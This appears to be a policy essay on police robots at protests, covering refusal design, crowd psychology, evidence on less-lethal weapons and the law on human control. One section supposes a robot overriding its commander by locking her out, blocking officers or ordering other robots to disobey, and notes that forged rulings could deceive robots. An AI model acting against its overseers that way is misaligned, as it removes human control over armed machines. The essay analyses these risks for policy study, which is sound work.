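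A protester could stop police robots with a forged court ruling, and a commander could get them to disperse a peaceful crowd by telling them it was armed. Officers can be deceived too, but they can phone the court or question the commander, and one officer's mistake does not necessarily spread to the others. If 40 robots run the same software, one forged document could stop them all. Identical robots would also lack the variety that made refusal unpredictable in Manila, and a government could remove every robot's ability to refuse with one software update.

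Refusal can also make it unclear who is responsible. In the British system, the gold commander is accountable for the operation. If robots refuse to hold a line and people get hurt, the commander can blame the software, and the software's maker can blame the commander's order. Some participants in the workshop worried that treating AI systems as legal actors would draw attention away from their developers. Whoever writes the rules for refusal also gains a veto over the police, and voters may not know who that is.

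These arguments assume that the commander answers to someone. They are strong when courts and an elected government can correct her, but weak when she is helping her superiors escape that control. Where the legal system works, a robot could therefore reasonably have a short list of absolute prohibitions and leave contested legal questions to people. The list would offer little protection if the people who maintained it were planning to seize power.

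### "Disperse this assembly"

Suppose a court has permitted a demonstration in Station Square until ten in the evening. At eight, the commander orders 40 robots to disperse it. If the crowd is peaceful and the permission still stands, the order is unlawful. But if some demonstrators have set fire to a building with people inside, the law lets police disperse the assembly despite the permission, because lives are in danger.

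| Design | Peaceful crowd | Occupied building on fire |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Disperses the crowd unlawfully | Disperses the crowd |
| Fixed ban on dispersing permitted assemblies | Refuses, if somebody has entered the court's ruling | Refuses until somebody lifts the ban |
| Law-following software | Refuses, if it finds the ruling and reads it correctly | Obeys, if it recognises the danger and knows the exception |
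| Model that refuses to help seize power illegitimately | Uncertain, since one dispersal rarely looks like a coup | Probably obeys |
| Two of three officials must sign | Waits, unless two officials approve | Obeys after two have signed, perhaps minutes late |

Law-following software gives the right answer in both cases if everything works, but more things have to work than with any other option. At ten past eight, an appeal court might suspend the permission while the mobile network is down, or someone might send the robots a forged notice of suspension. The official who signs as magistrate could confirm the ruling by phone. In the second case, though, people could die during a delay of a few minutes, so the officials would need to be on call and following events before the fire started. They could sign in advance for an emergency such as a fire, but a dishonest commander could then claim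 that one had begun.

### Refusing and resisting

When a robot refuses an order to use force, the result is usually less dangerous than if it had obeyed. If it refuses to fire a net, for example, the commander can still send officers. The main exception is when someone needs immediate protection. However, a robot that refuses to stop firing, move back or open an exit can injure people. Engineers could therefore let the software refuse orders to start or increase force, but not orders to stop, withdraw or shut down.

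A robot that acted against its commander would be much more dangerous than one that only refused an order. It might lock her out of its controls, block her officers or order other robots to disobey. If it had misjudged the law, an armed machine would be acting on that mistake with nobody in control of it.

None of the four proposals asks for this, though some go beyond simple refusal. Arkin's governor only blocks use of the weapon, but Arkin also suggested that robots could watch soldiers and report breaches of the laws of war. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline as a conscientious objector, but bars it from using deception or sabotage and from resisting shutdown. For now, Claude should also basically rule out reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Under the proposal to require several signatures, the machine has no choice to make.

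*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, defines a law-following agent by what it refuses to do, but some laws require action. Many American states, for example, require police officers to intervene when a colleague uses excessive force. If lawmakers applied that duty to robots unchanged, a robot might have to push between an officer and a protester based on a few seconds of video. The paper leaves open which laws an agent must follow, so lawmakers could require police robots to follow only laws that prohibit actions.

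A robot that refuses should lock its launcher, tell the commander which rule applies and log the order. It should still obey instructions to move or shut down. If the commander still wants the square cleared, she has to ask human officers, who can refuse as well. In Du Bo's scenario she would have no officers in the square to ask.

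## Would relying on robots mean less force against crowds, or more?

Robots could change how much force police use in each operation and how often commanders decide to disperse a crowd. Supporters mostly expect gentler operations, while critics expect more frequent ones, and both could be right. Suppose a police department disperses 10 gatherings a year and injures 20 people each time, for a total of 200. If robots halved the injuries per operation, but the department dispersed 25 gatherings a year because dispersing them had become easier, it would injure 250 people. In this example, robots reduce the total only if the department disperses fewer than 20 gatherings a year.

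### A robot has no life to defend

An officer who sees a man running at her with an iron bar may have to hurt him to protect herself. If he runs at a robot with nobody near it, the police can let him hit it and arrest him later. A robot doesn't panic, it won't lash out after an hour of insults, and it can wait as long as its battery lasts. Ronald Arkin has similarly argued that military robots can hold fire when they are unsure of a target because they don't need to protect themselves.

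American self-defence law supports part of this argument. A person using force must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportionate to the threat. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) applies these principles to people who defend themselves against robots. Because a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, a person may be justified in destroying one even if it poses only a minor threat to her.

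The same reasoning limits what police can do when somebody attacks a robot. Neither the robot nor an operator safely at a desk can claim self-defence. Police could still use some force to protect property or arrest the attacker, but much less than a threat to an officer's life would justify. *Maintaining Confidence in Police Use of Force in Western Liberal Democracies* explains that the European Convention on Human Rights allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary and serves a purpose permitted by law. Those purposes include defending a person and lawfully quelling a riot, but not protecting property.

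This doesn't help much if people are standing behind the robot, or if the attacker is trying to take its weapon. It also requires a commander who is willing to lose robots. If she treats each one as too expensive to lose, or the manufacturer programs it to protect itself, the police may use force to save a robot.

People may also have good reason to fight a robot. Zhu and colleagues describe the American case *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another man and then stepped back. The court held that stepping back restored his right to self-defence, because people understand it as a sign that someone has stopped fighting. Robots have no accepted signal like this, and a person in a crowd can't tell whether a robot that reverses is leaving or making room to charge. Zhu and colleagues therefore think the law should excuse self-defence against robots more readily than self-defence against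 people.

If a robot pressed a woman against a railing, she might push it over and have a good legal defence. The operator, watching through the robot's camera, might see only an attack on police property and respond with force. Zhu and colleagues recommend that robot makers state publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's. A police force could make the same promise before an operation, although some protesters would probably take it as permission to smash the robots.

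### When force costs the user less

When officers disperse a crowd, some of them may get hurt and all of them are taken away from other duties, so a commander has reasons to tolerate a noisy but harmless crowd. Robots would weaken those reasons even though the crowd would be no more dangerous. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether leaders would then disperse crowds sooner. Police have dropped tear gas from drones in Gaza and Haryana, but this doesn't show whether they would have left the same crowds alone without drones.

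Distance may also weaken the user's restraint. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. With the victim in another room, 65% continued to the highest level. This fell to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to press his hand onto a metal plate. The experiments did not involve robots or crowds. Stott (2026), in *Crowd psychology and the politics of co‐production*, also notes later criticism that accounts of Milgram's work hide how much people resisted. Video may reduce the effect of distance, since some American military drone crews have reported symptoms of trauma after watching the results of their strikes on a screen.

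The evidence is better on whether police use a new less-lethal weapon instead of other force or in addition to it. Chicago's police department began issuing Tasers to patrol officers in 2010. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger, 2018) found that Taser use rose sharply, at first with little reduction in other force. After retraining, officers more often used Tasers instead of other kinds of force, but there was no evidence that they fired their guns less. Injuries fell among officers but not among civilians.

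In a randomised trial with the City of London Police, reported in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (2019), Barak Ariel and colleagues compared shifts on which officers visibly carried Tasers with shifts on which they did not. Officers used force 48% more often on the Taser shifts, although they rarely used the Taser. One explanation is that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive and officers then respond with force.

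Both studies concern officers on ordinary patrol, so they can't show how commanders would use robots against a crowd. They suggest that buying a milder weapon is not enough to reduce force, and that training and rules affect whether it replaces a harsher one. A police department could require commanders to record, before sending in robots, whether they would have used officers to disperse the same crowd. If commanders often answer no, the robots have lowered the threshold for using force.

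### How a crowd unites against the police

The crowd's reaction also affects how much force police use. Gustave Le Bon, a late nineteenth-century French writer, argued that people in crowds lose their individual judgement and become easy to lead. British public-order training still taught his ideas in 2009, according to Stott. That April, Ian Tomlinson, a bystander trying to leave the area, died after an officer pushed him over during the G20 protests in London. The police inspectorate then rejected Le Bon's theory as a basis for policing and recommended a newer one, the elaborated social identity model.

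The social psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury developed this model, in which people in a crowd can shift from a personal identity to a shared one with its own norms. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* points out that some crowds, such as shoppers, are in the same place but don't share an identity.

Police can accidentally give a crowd a shared identity. A square might hold students, families and a dozen people throwing bottles, whom most of the others dislike. If the police decide that the whole crowd is dangerous and drive everyone back with shields, the students and families now have something in common with the bottle-throwers, because the police have treated them all as enemies. Reicher, Stott and colleagues (2004), in *An integrated approach to crowd psychology and public order policing*, argue that people who at first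 opposed violence may then side with those who want a fight. The police see the crowd turn hostile and conclude that they were right to think it dangerous.

If police behaviour helps cause riots, changing it should help prevent them. Portuguese police tested this idea at the 2004 European football championship. In all the major host cities they tried to distinguish between groups of fans and to help those behaving lawfully, and there was little conflict. The result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the approach worked, because nobody could rerun the tournament with conventional policing.

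Dialogue policing applies the same idea to protests. Sweden's dialogue police and Britain's police liaison teams talk to protesters before and during an event. In Columbus, Ohio, dialogue officers also gather information, help protesters carry out lawful plans, take part in command decisions and try to calm disputes. Dialogue officers can explain why a road is closed, or tell the commander that a group is only waiting for its bus.

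Much of the evidence is observational. For example, *Advances in Liaison Based Public Order Policing in England* (Stott, Scothern and Gorringe, 2014) draws on direct observation of six protests in two English cities. Stott helped to develop the American programmes that he now describes as successful, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

In *The effect of apparent Police power at demonstrations against right‐wing populism*, Becker, Hartwich and Radke (2024) tested one part of the theory in an experiment. Participants walked on a treadmill in virtual reality, in a march with about 150 simulated protesters. After three and a half minutes, a police line blocked the street. Some participants saw officers in ordinary uniform, and others saw officers in riot gear, with helmets, shields and batons. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

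| Average rating | Ordinary uniform | Riot gear |
|---|---|---|
| Police legitimacy, first study (155 people) | 4.90 | 4.02 |
| Wish to resist, first study | 2.90 | 2.61 |
| Police legitimacy, second study (97 people) | 3.89 | 2.57 |
| Anger at police, second study | 2.66 | 3.22 |
| Intention to resist, second study | 3.60 | 4.26 |

Riot gear made the same police action seem less legitimate in both studies, but it increased resistance only in the second. The small difference in resistance in the first study could easily be due to chance. That study asked whether people wanted to break through the police line. The second used a wider measure that included chanting and signing a petition, so its result is little evidence about violence. Riot gear also made participants more anxious, which might discourage some people from fighting.

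In the second study, riot gear mainly affected people who felt only weakly attached to the protest movement. The theory would predict this, because they had the most room to move towards the rest of the crowd. Becker and colleagues advise caution about this result because the sample was small. Most participants were also young Germans, and most were women.

### What this predicts for a line of robots

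None of these studies used robots, so this is a prediction. People would probably see a line of identical robots as treating everybody alike, particularly if the robots could not tell a photographer from a rioter. Nobody could ask the robots why the street was closed. If one of them knocked over a child, people could not blame a single bad officer, because the other robots would be running the same software. The theory therefore predicts that an advancing robot line would unite a mixed crowd faster than officers in ordinary uniform who talked to people would.

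The crowd might also be more willing to attack, since many people who would never hit an officer might kick a robot. Once someone had tipped one over to cheers, others would know it could be done. Police might then send officers to retrieve the robots, exposing those officers to danger the robots were meant to keep them away from.

Zhu and colleagues report that residents of several American cities objected to police robots, with one critic calling a robot "another danger for Black & Latino residents". Police departments did not always answer requests for information about the robots' purpose. Given this history, these residents might regard a line of robots as illegitimate even before it moved.

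But people might treat the robots like a fence. An unarmed robot that stands still and opens a gap when asked could provoke less anger than officers in helmets. People would probably be more likely to see it as an opponent if it moved towards them. Researchers could test this by repeating Becker and colleagues' experiment with one group facing a line of robots and another facing a metal barrier.

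Reicher has proposed four principles for public order policing, which the Scottish Institute for Policing Research lists as education, facilitation, communication and differentiation. Police would learn what different groups want, help them with their lawful aims, talk to them and avoid treating them all alike. Robots could help a little, for example by announcing in several languages which exits are open, but protesters could not reply to an announcement to say that an exit is locked.

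### How people respond to security robots

The closest experiments to a test of an armed police robot are a series of online studies of a guard robot. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 people a two-minute video of a robot at a checkpoint. It let two men through and refused a third, who looked confused and came closer to scan his badge again. The robot warned him, then shone a dazzling strobe light at him. The researchers deliberately made it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

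Viewers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like to use such a robot in various places. A military installation scored 3.46, a police station 2.89 and crowd control at a public event 2.36. Women trusted the robot somewhat more than men did, but Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which women tended to be less receptive than men to police patrol robots, so it would be unwise to generalise about either sex.

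*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) found that a robot's reliability affected how much its 320 participants trusted it. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) found that 340 people trusted a security robot more when its stated aims were benevolent than when they were self-protective. The difference may matter most when the robot can decide what to do. This is another reason for police not to let robots use force to protect themselves.

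These studies are better evidence of whether voters would accept such robots than of what a crowd would do in a riot. In the first two, people watched a robot use its device on somebody else. Participants throughout the series were answering questions rather than facing a robot in the street, and they had no friends beside them or grievance against the police.

Research on whether people obey robots has had mixed results. McClurg cites one study in which people complied more with a robot security guard that seemed more human, and another in which they were less likely to accept punishment from a robot. Giving a robot more authority increased compliance in one experiment and reduced it in another.

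In an experiment by Cormier and colleagues (2013), a small robot or a person told participants to keep renaming computer files. Of those with the robot, 46% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86% of those with the person. The experiment had only 27 participants, and the task was boring but harmless.

People may respond differently when a robot offers help instead of giving orders. Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot presented as a guide to the exit, although about half had just seen it guide people badly. People in a crush might therefore follow a robot towards an exit, even the wrong one, after ignoring its earlier order to go home.

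McClurg's virtual-reality study, in which volunteers played a school shooter, tested whether robots could obstruct someone who had no intention of obeying. The average number of victims varied a great deal between conditions:

| Condition | Average victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot approaches aggressively | 32.1 |
| Aggressive approach, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Robot follows at a distance, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
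| Aggressive approach, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The simulations with a robot had 25.5% fewer victims overall than those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant after McClurg corrected for the number of comparisons. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the smoke, which made it hard to aim. A robot that gets in the way of one gunman could save lives, but smoke in a packed square could hide the exits and frighten people whom police want to leave calmly. McClurg notes that smoke might also slow victims trying to escape.

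Hangzhou police officer Chen Sanchuan told the newspaper Hangzhou Daily that people were "more willing to accept" reminders from the force's traffic robots than from officers, SOFX reports. No published comparison of how often people complied supports his remark. He could be right, since a reminder from a novel machine may be less embarrassing than one from an officer. But cyclists who accept a reminder to wear a helmet may still refuse a robot's request to leave a protest, because leaving means giving up what they came to do.

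### When officers leave the street

If robots replaced officers completely, the police would lose several kinds of help that have little to do with force. For example, a liaison officer might learn from the organiser that the last speech will finish in ten minutes and persuade the commander to wait. A robot ordered to clear the square at nine would start then, unless the organiser could reach someone with authority to change the order.

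Officers also give first aid. If someone collapses near the front of the crowd, they can clear a space, start chest compressions and carry the person to an ambulance. A robot could call for help, and a drone might bring a defibrillator, but a bystander would have to use it. The robots would also have to move aside for the ambulance crew.

Human discretion often consists of small exceptions. Officers may let a father cross the line to fetch his daughter, or ignore a teenager who swears at them. Engineers could write rules for some of these cases, but people would soon learn to claim they had a daughter on the other side. An officer can check such a claim by looking at the man, asking a question and walking over with him. Officers can also use discretion unfairly, so a robot might have the advantage of applying the same rule to everybody.

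When robots replace officers, protesters also lose someone to complain to or warn. A protester can ask an officer for her name or number, or tell her that a gate is blocked while there is still time to open it. Police could put a number, a microphone and a screen on each robot and connect them to its operator. But an operator with six robots could talk through only one at a time, and she would also have to approve any use of force. Police would therefore need separate staff to answer protesters during disorder, or dialogue officers standing beside the robots.

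## What human control do law and contract require?

Most of the rules that apply to police robots were written for human officers. Some forbid particular weapons and others govern who may buy them, but hardly any specify what a person must do before a robot uses force. Campaigners and many lawyers propose a standard of "meaningful human control", under which a person understands the situation, has the time and power to change the outcome, and is accountable for it. An officer with ten seconds to review each request would struggle to meet this standard.

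### Necessity, proportionality and precaution

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects life, physical integrity and peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors the treaty and publishes interpretations called general comments. These do not bind governments by themselves, but courts often give them weight. General Comment 37 (2020) covers assemblies. The United States and every EU country have ratified the treaty. China, which has the most police robots, signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the comment has less legal weight there.

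Three of the comment's principles on the use of force matter most for robots:

- **Necessity:** police may use only the minimum force they need for a lawful purpose, and must stop when the need has passed.
- **Proportionality:** the force must not be greater than the purpose justifies.
- **Precaution:** police must plan the operation so that they are less likely to need force and fewer people get hurt.

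Suppose a man throws a bottle, misses, and sits down on the kerb. Firing a net at him might have been necessary five seconds earlier but may no longer be. If he is instead standing at the top of some steps, a net could be disproportionate because he might fall and break his neck. If the commander sent net-firing robots to a square full of steps without considering falls, she had failed to take precautions even before anyone threw anything.

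The principle of precaution covers decisions made weeks before an operation, such as which robot to buy and how many to send. General Comment 37 requires strict independent testing of all weapons, specific training for the officers who carry them, and monitoring of the weapons' effects. A police force that skipped the tests could therefore breach its duties even if a person approved every shot.

Other rules in the comment are written as if a person makes the decisions. Only a duly authorised official may order the dispersal of a peaceful assembly, so software running a headquarters could not lawfully give that order. Before using force, police must exhaust non-violent means and give a warning, unless doing so would clearly be ineffective. They must report every use of force, and if anyone was hurt the report must include the reasons, which a log entry such as "threat rating 0.93" would hardly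 provide.

The blockade in Du Bo's scenario would face a similar problem, because vehicles that surrounded everyone in the square would trap people who had done nothing. Police may contain a section of a crowd only to deal with actual or imminent violence from that section, and should as far as possible contain only people directly linked to the violence.

A government might call such an uprising an armed conflict to escape these rules. Under the comment, police rules still govern the use of force at peaceful assemblies during a conflict. Civilians in a crowd lose their protection from lethal attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

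### The gap for less-lethal force

Paragraph 95 of General Comment 37 bans some remote and autonomous weapons and discourages others, but it does not cover the kind that Nexwise claims to sell.

| Force used at an assembly | Position under General Comment 37 |
|---|---|
| Lethal force by a fully autonomous weapon | Prohibited in all cases |
| Any weapon under remote control | Allowed "only with great caution"; the state is fully responsible |
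| Less-lethal force by a fully autonomous weapon | No specific rule, so the general principles apply |
| An unarmed robot that pushes or blocks people | No specific rule, so the general principles and the limits on containment apply |

The Committee first planned a wider ban that covered both lethal and less-lethal force. Christof Heyns, the South African lawyer who drafted the comment, proposed it. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019) shows members discussing it on 7 November 2019. Heyns had inserted "meaningful" before "human intervention" so that a token human role would not be enough. He said the text did not bar drones, since their use might be tolerable when someone had taken hostages, but he thought the Committee was not yet well placed to give detailed guidance. One member asked to change "should never be used" to "shall never be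 used", and Heyns agreed.

According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019), committee members agreed that autonomous weapons were not available yet but that the text should prohibit them anyway. The consultation draft from the UN Human Rights Committee (2019) included less-lethal force. The version adopted in July 2020 mentions only lethal force and does not explain the change.

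A government that wanted to use a net-firing robot could argue that the Committee considered a ban and dropped it. Critics could reply that somebody must still judge whether each use of force is necessary, and that a robot cannot. The government might answer that its commander made this judgement in advance by allowing nets only against people who raise a knife. That answer is plausible for a raised knife at close range, but much weaker for the "suspicious or hostile behaviour" that Nexwise advertises, because a commander cannot judge in advance whether force will be necessary against everyone who fits that description.

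The paragraph's footnote also gives the critics some support. It cites a 2016 report by two UN special rapporteurs, one of them Heyns, which recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and made no exception for less-lethal ones.

The line between lethal and less-lethal force is also uncertain. The comment allows rubber-coated metal bullets only in the same circumstances as firearms, because they can kill, so a robot that fired them on its own might well fall under the ban. A net or an electric shock kills less often, but either could cause a fatal fall down a flight of steps.

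The UN's guidance on less-lethal weapons (2020), which General Comment 37 cites repeatedly, narrows the gap by regulating individual weapons and their effects. For example, the comment relies on it in stating that police should not use tear gas in confined spaces, or use force likely to cause more than negligible injury against people who are only resisting passively. These rules apply whether an officer throws the tear gas canister or a drone drops it. They would forbid netting someone who had sat down in the road if the net was likely to cause more than negligible injury, but they do not require a person to approve each use of a net.

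### Weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers in armed conflict. A 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a new agreement under the treaty would probably not cover a police robot in Station Square.

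The draft under discussion also covers only "lethal" systems. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), from the group of government experts that runs the talks, begins its definition with a phrase limiting it to the scope of the convention. The phrase is in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. Even if negotiators removed it, the definition would not cover nets and gas, because the word "lethal" would remain.

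On 21 November 2026 a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia had opposed binding rules. The conference president said the coming work would be to decide which weapons states can prohibit or regulate under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

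Campaigners have tried to bring policing into the debate. WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, has pointed to the use of AI in border control and policing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) criticised the draft because states had not dealt with autonomous weapons aimed at people. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to ban systems that directly target humans. Such a ban would come closest to covering police robots, but if it were written for war, it would need a separate step before it applied to police.

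Even the word "control" is in dispute. WILPF reports that at one session in 2026 the American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander who carefully chose a robot's settings in the morning might satisfy that wording even if they could not stop a shot in the evening. This matters because, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will strike, or when and where.

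A ban in war does not always apply to policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it in riots.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a net-firing robot?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a detailed duty of human oversight, in Article 14. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can do the following:

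- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The police force, as the system's user, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. But the oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a stop button would be a poor way to oversee a net that launches within a second.

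All this depends on whether the robot counts as high-risk. The law enforcement uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk cover tools that work like lie detectors, assess the reliability of evidence, estimate someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, or profile people during investigations. The list does not mention robots, weapons or the use of force. A net-firing robot would therefore be high-risk only if some part of its software had one of the listed uses.

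| What the robot's software does | Is it high-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Compares faces in the crowd with a watchlist | Yes, as remote biometric identification |
| Estimates how likely someone is to commit a crime | Yes, under the law enforcement heading, if the Act allows it at all |
| Infers from someone's body or movements that he intends harm | Probably, because the Act's definition of "emotion recognition" includes intentions |
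| Detects a raised knife and fires a net | Probably not |

The last two rows may describe the same robot. If Nexwise sold its robot dog in Europe as able to recognise hostile people, the Act would probably apply to that function. If the company described it as a detector of raised objects, it could argue that recognising an obvious gesture is not emotion recognition. Police lawyers might reply that judging a person's behaviour amounts to profiling, and a court would have to decide.

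A product can also be high-risk because another EU safety law covers it, but this probably doesn't apply to police robots, since EU machinery law excludes weapons and machines specially built for police. The European Commission could close the gap without a new act of parliament, because it can add uses to Annex III within the existing headings. "Deciding to use force on a person" would fit under the law enforcement heading.

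The oversight duty is also not in force yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other safety laws, the duty will apply from 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

Until then, an older law may matter more. Article 11 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly harm a person, unless EU or national law authorises them with safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Being caught in a net is surely a significant harm, and video of an identifiable person is personal data. On this reading, a European force would need a specific legal basis before letting a robot fire a net by itself. But the right to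 human intervention is of little use to someone already caught. Lawmakers also wrote the directive for data processing, so its application to a robot is untested.

The AI Act's rules on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025. Police may use it in public places only to search for certain victims or missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The listed crimes include murder and grievous bodily injury but not rioting. Police therefore could not scan a square for everyone with a record of disorder.

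Article 14 will also require two competent people to separately confirm any remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, though national lawmakers can exempt police where they consider this disproportionate. None of these identification rules would apply to a robot that selects people by what they are doing, because it does not compare them with a database. European law therefore controls facial recognition far more tightly than the recognition of violence, even though software is fairly good at recognising faces and bad at recognising violence.

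### American rules on approval and weapons

The United States has no federal law on how much a person must control a police robot. The Constitution requires any force police use to be reasonable, and states, cities and departments add their own rules. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari call the result "anemic" in *Regulating Police Robots*.

California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires police to get approval from their city council or county board, at a public meeting, for a written policy on "military equipment". The law covers ground and aerial vehicles that are "unmanned, remotely piloted", as well as tear gas and flash-bang grenades. The elected body may approve the equipment only if it determines that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. Police must then publish a yearly report on its use.

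This wording may not cover a robot that nobody pilots. A council can add other equipment to the list, but someone must first notice the omission. A separate California law, AB 48, allows only trained officers to deploy tear gas and impact projectiles at protests, and only in certain dangerous situations. A court would also have to decide whether an officer "deploys" gas when she switches on a robot that later releases it by itself.

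AB 481 led to the best-known American vote on armed robots. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and this risk outweighed any other option. Police said they might fit a robot with explosives, as in Dallas. A week later, after protests, the supervisors withdrew permission. Isaacs and colleagues note that police in Oakland had also sought armed robots. In both cities a person would have operated the robot, so the argument was about killing by remote control and hardly about autonomy.

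North Dakota distinguished lethal weapons from other weapons in 2015, five years before General Comment 37 did. The original bill would have banned all weapons on police drones, but legislators narrowed the ban to lethal ones, which left police free to arm drones with tear gas or electric-shock devices. The ban applies whether a pilot or software releases the weapon.

Newer rules tend to require disclosure. New York City's Local Law 56 of 2025 amended the city's law on police surveillance technology. As a result, the NYPD published a separate policy for its tactical robots in February 2026. The policy prohibits using the robots for crowd control, surveillance, routine patrols with officers, traffic enforcement, facial recognition, or immobilising a suspect or vehicle.

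The policy also comes close to a complete standard of human control. A supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is appropriate. A trained operator then stays at the scene, directs the robot's movements by hand and keeps continuous control. An officer who misuses a robot faces disciplinary and possibly criminal penalties. Under these rules, a human is in the loop for both the robot's movement and anything its arm does, and one operator would find it very hard to run six robots at once.

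However, the policy covers three models of ground robot and not the department's drones. The NYPD also wrote the policy itself. To allow another use, it would have to prepare an addendum that the public could read, but it would not need a vote like San Francisco's. The department does not seek a court's permission before sending in a robot, because it uses them only in emergencies. Street disorder is easily called an emergency, so the main limit on using the robots there is the explicit ban on crowd control.

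A Massachusetts bill, first filed in 2023 with support from Boston Dynamics, would ban the sale and use of robots with weapons mounted on them, with exceptions for the armed forces and bomb disposal.

### What is public about Chinese rules

China's main published rules on police use of force date from 1996, long before its police had robots. They require officers to keep casualties and damage as low as possible and generally to give a warning before using batons, tear gas or water cannon. An illegal assembly or demonstration is one ground for using such equipment. By contrast, General Comment 37 does not let police disperse an assembly merely because its organisers failed to notify them.

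The 1996 rules give powers to police officers, so a lawyer could argue that an officer has to decide on each use of force. Chinese authorities have not publicly explained whether they apply this reading to robots. Public accounts of the Nexwise dog mention no legal duty to keep its automatic net switched off, though there could be unpublished internal instructions. In the Geneva talks, China has proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, which must, among other things, be lethal and impossible to stop once started. That ban would not cover a robot dog with a net and a stop button, which meets neither of these conditions.

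### What manufacturers forbid

Manufacturers can also restrict armed robots through their sales contracts. Boston Dynamics' terms forbid customers to use Spot as a weapon, to enable a weapon, or to harm or intimidate people, according to Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal*. On paper, these terms are stricter than General Comment 37 or North Dakota's law because they make no exception for less-lethal weapons or remote control. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other makers, including the Chinese company Unitree, publicly pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots.

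Two cases in 2026 tested how far Boston Dynamics would apply its rules. In May, Semafor reported that the company had agreed to sell Spot to a police equipment supplier that planned to fit the robot with flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. Boston Dynamics' internal ethics committee had approved the sale, partly because the robot could make some situations safer for police.

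Boston Dynamics employees objected to the sale at a company-wide meeting. Former staff told Semafor they had feared that police would use the robots against protesters and that the company could not control how police used them. The company soon cancelled the sale. A spokesperson said its terms had already barred use in protest control and limited the robot to hostage situations and armed or barricaded suspects. She said the company cancelled because the sale put the anti-weaponisation pledge at risk.

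The pledge did not change between the approval and the cancellation, so its wording alone did not decide the outcome. The committee evidently thought that a flash-bang on a robot could comply with it, and management changed its mind within days of the staff's protest. A customer's lawyer could find this way of applying the pledge unpredictable, and it could reassure protesters only as long as the staff keep watching.

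In the second case, by contrast, the Department of Homeland Security awarded a contract in September worth about $1.3 million, or $325,000 per robot, for four modified Spots for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The seller is Radeco, a Connecticut company that adds an arm, a thermal camera and other sensors. About 300 Boston Dynamics employees, roughly a fifth of the workforce, signed a petition against the deal, nearly half of them anonymously, but management went ahead.

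International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* reports that ICE plans to use the robots mainly to inspect tunnels and other dangerous places. ICE intends them for its criminal investigators, not primarily for the branch that detains and deports migrants. Boston Dynamics denied that the robots would support deportations and said a reference to detention in the procurement documents was standard wording. The company has found no breach of its terms.

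The company's two decisions are consistent if its rule concerns what people attach to the robot, since a flash-bang is close to a weapon and a thermal camera isn't. The employees were more worried about who would use the robot and for what. The ban on intimidation might cover some of these concerns, since a robot dog that opens the door during a raid could terrify a family without carrying anything. But a manufacturer that took this view would have to refuse many ordinary police customers.

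### What a maker can do after the sale

After delivering a robot, a manufacturer has to learn of any misuse before it can act. The NYPD keeps no video from its robots, and few police forces would volunteer evidence of a breach to a supplier. Boston Dynamics has less direct contact with ICE when it sells through a company such as Radeco, although ICE still has to follow Boston Dynamics' terms.

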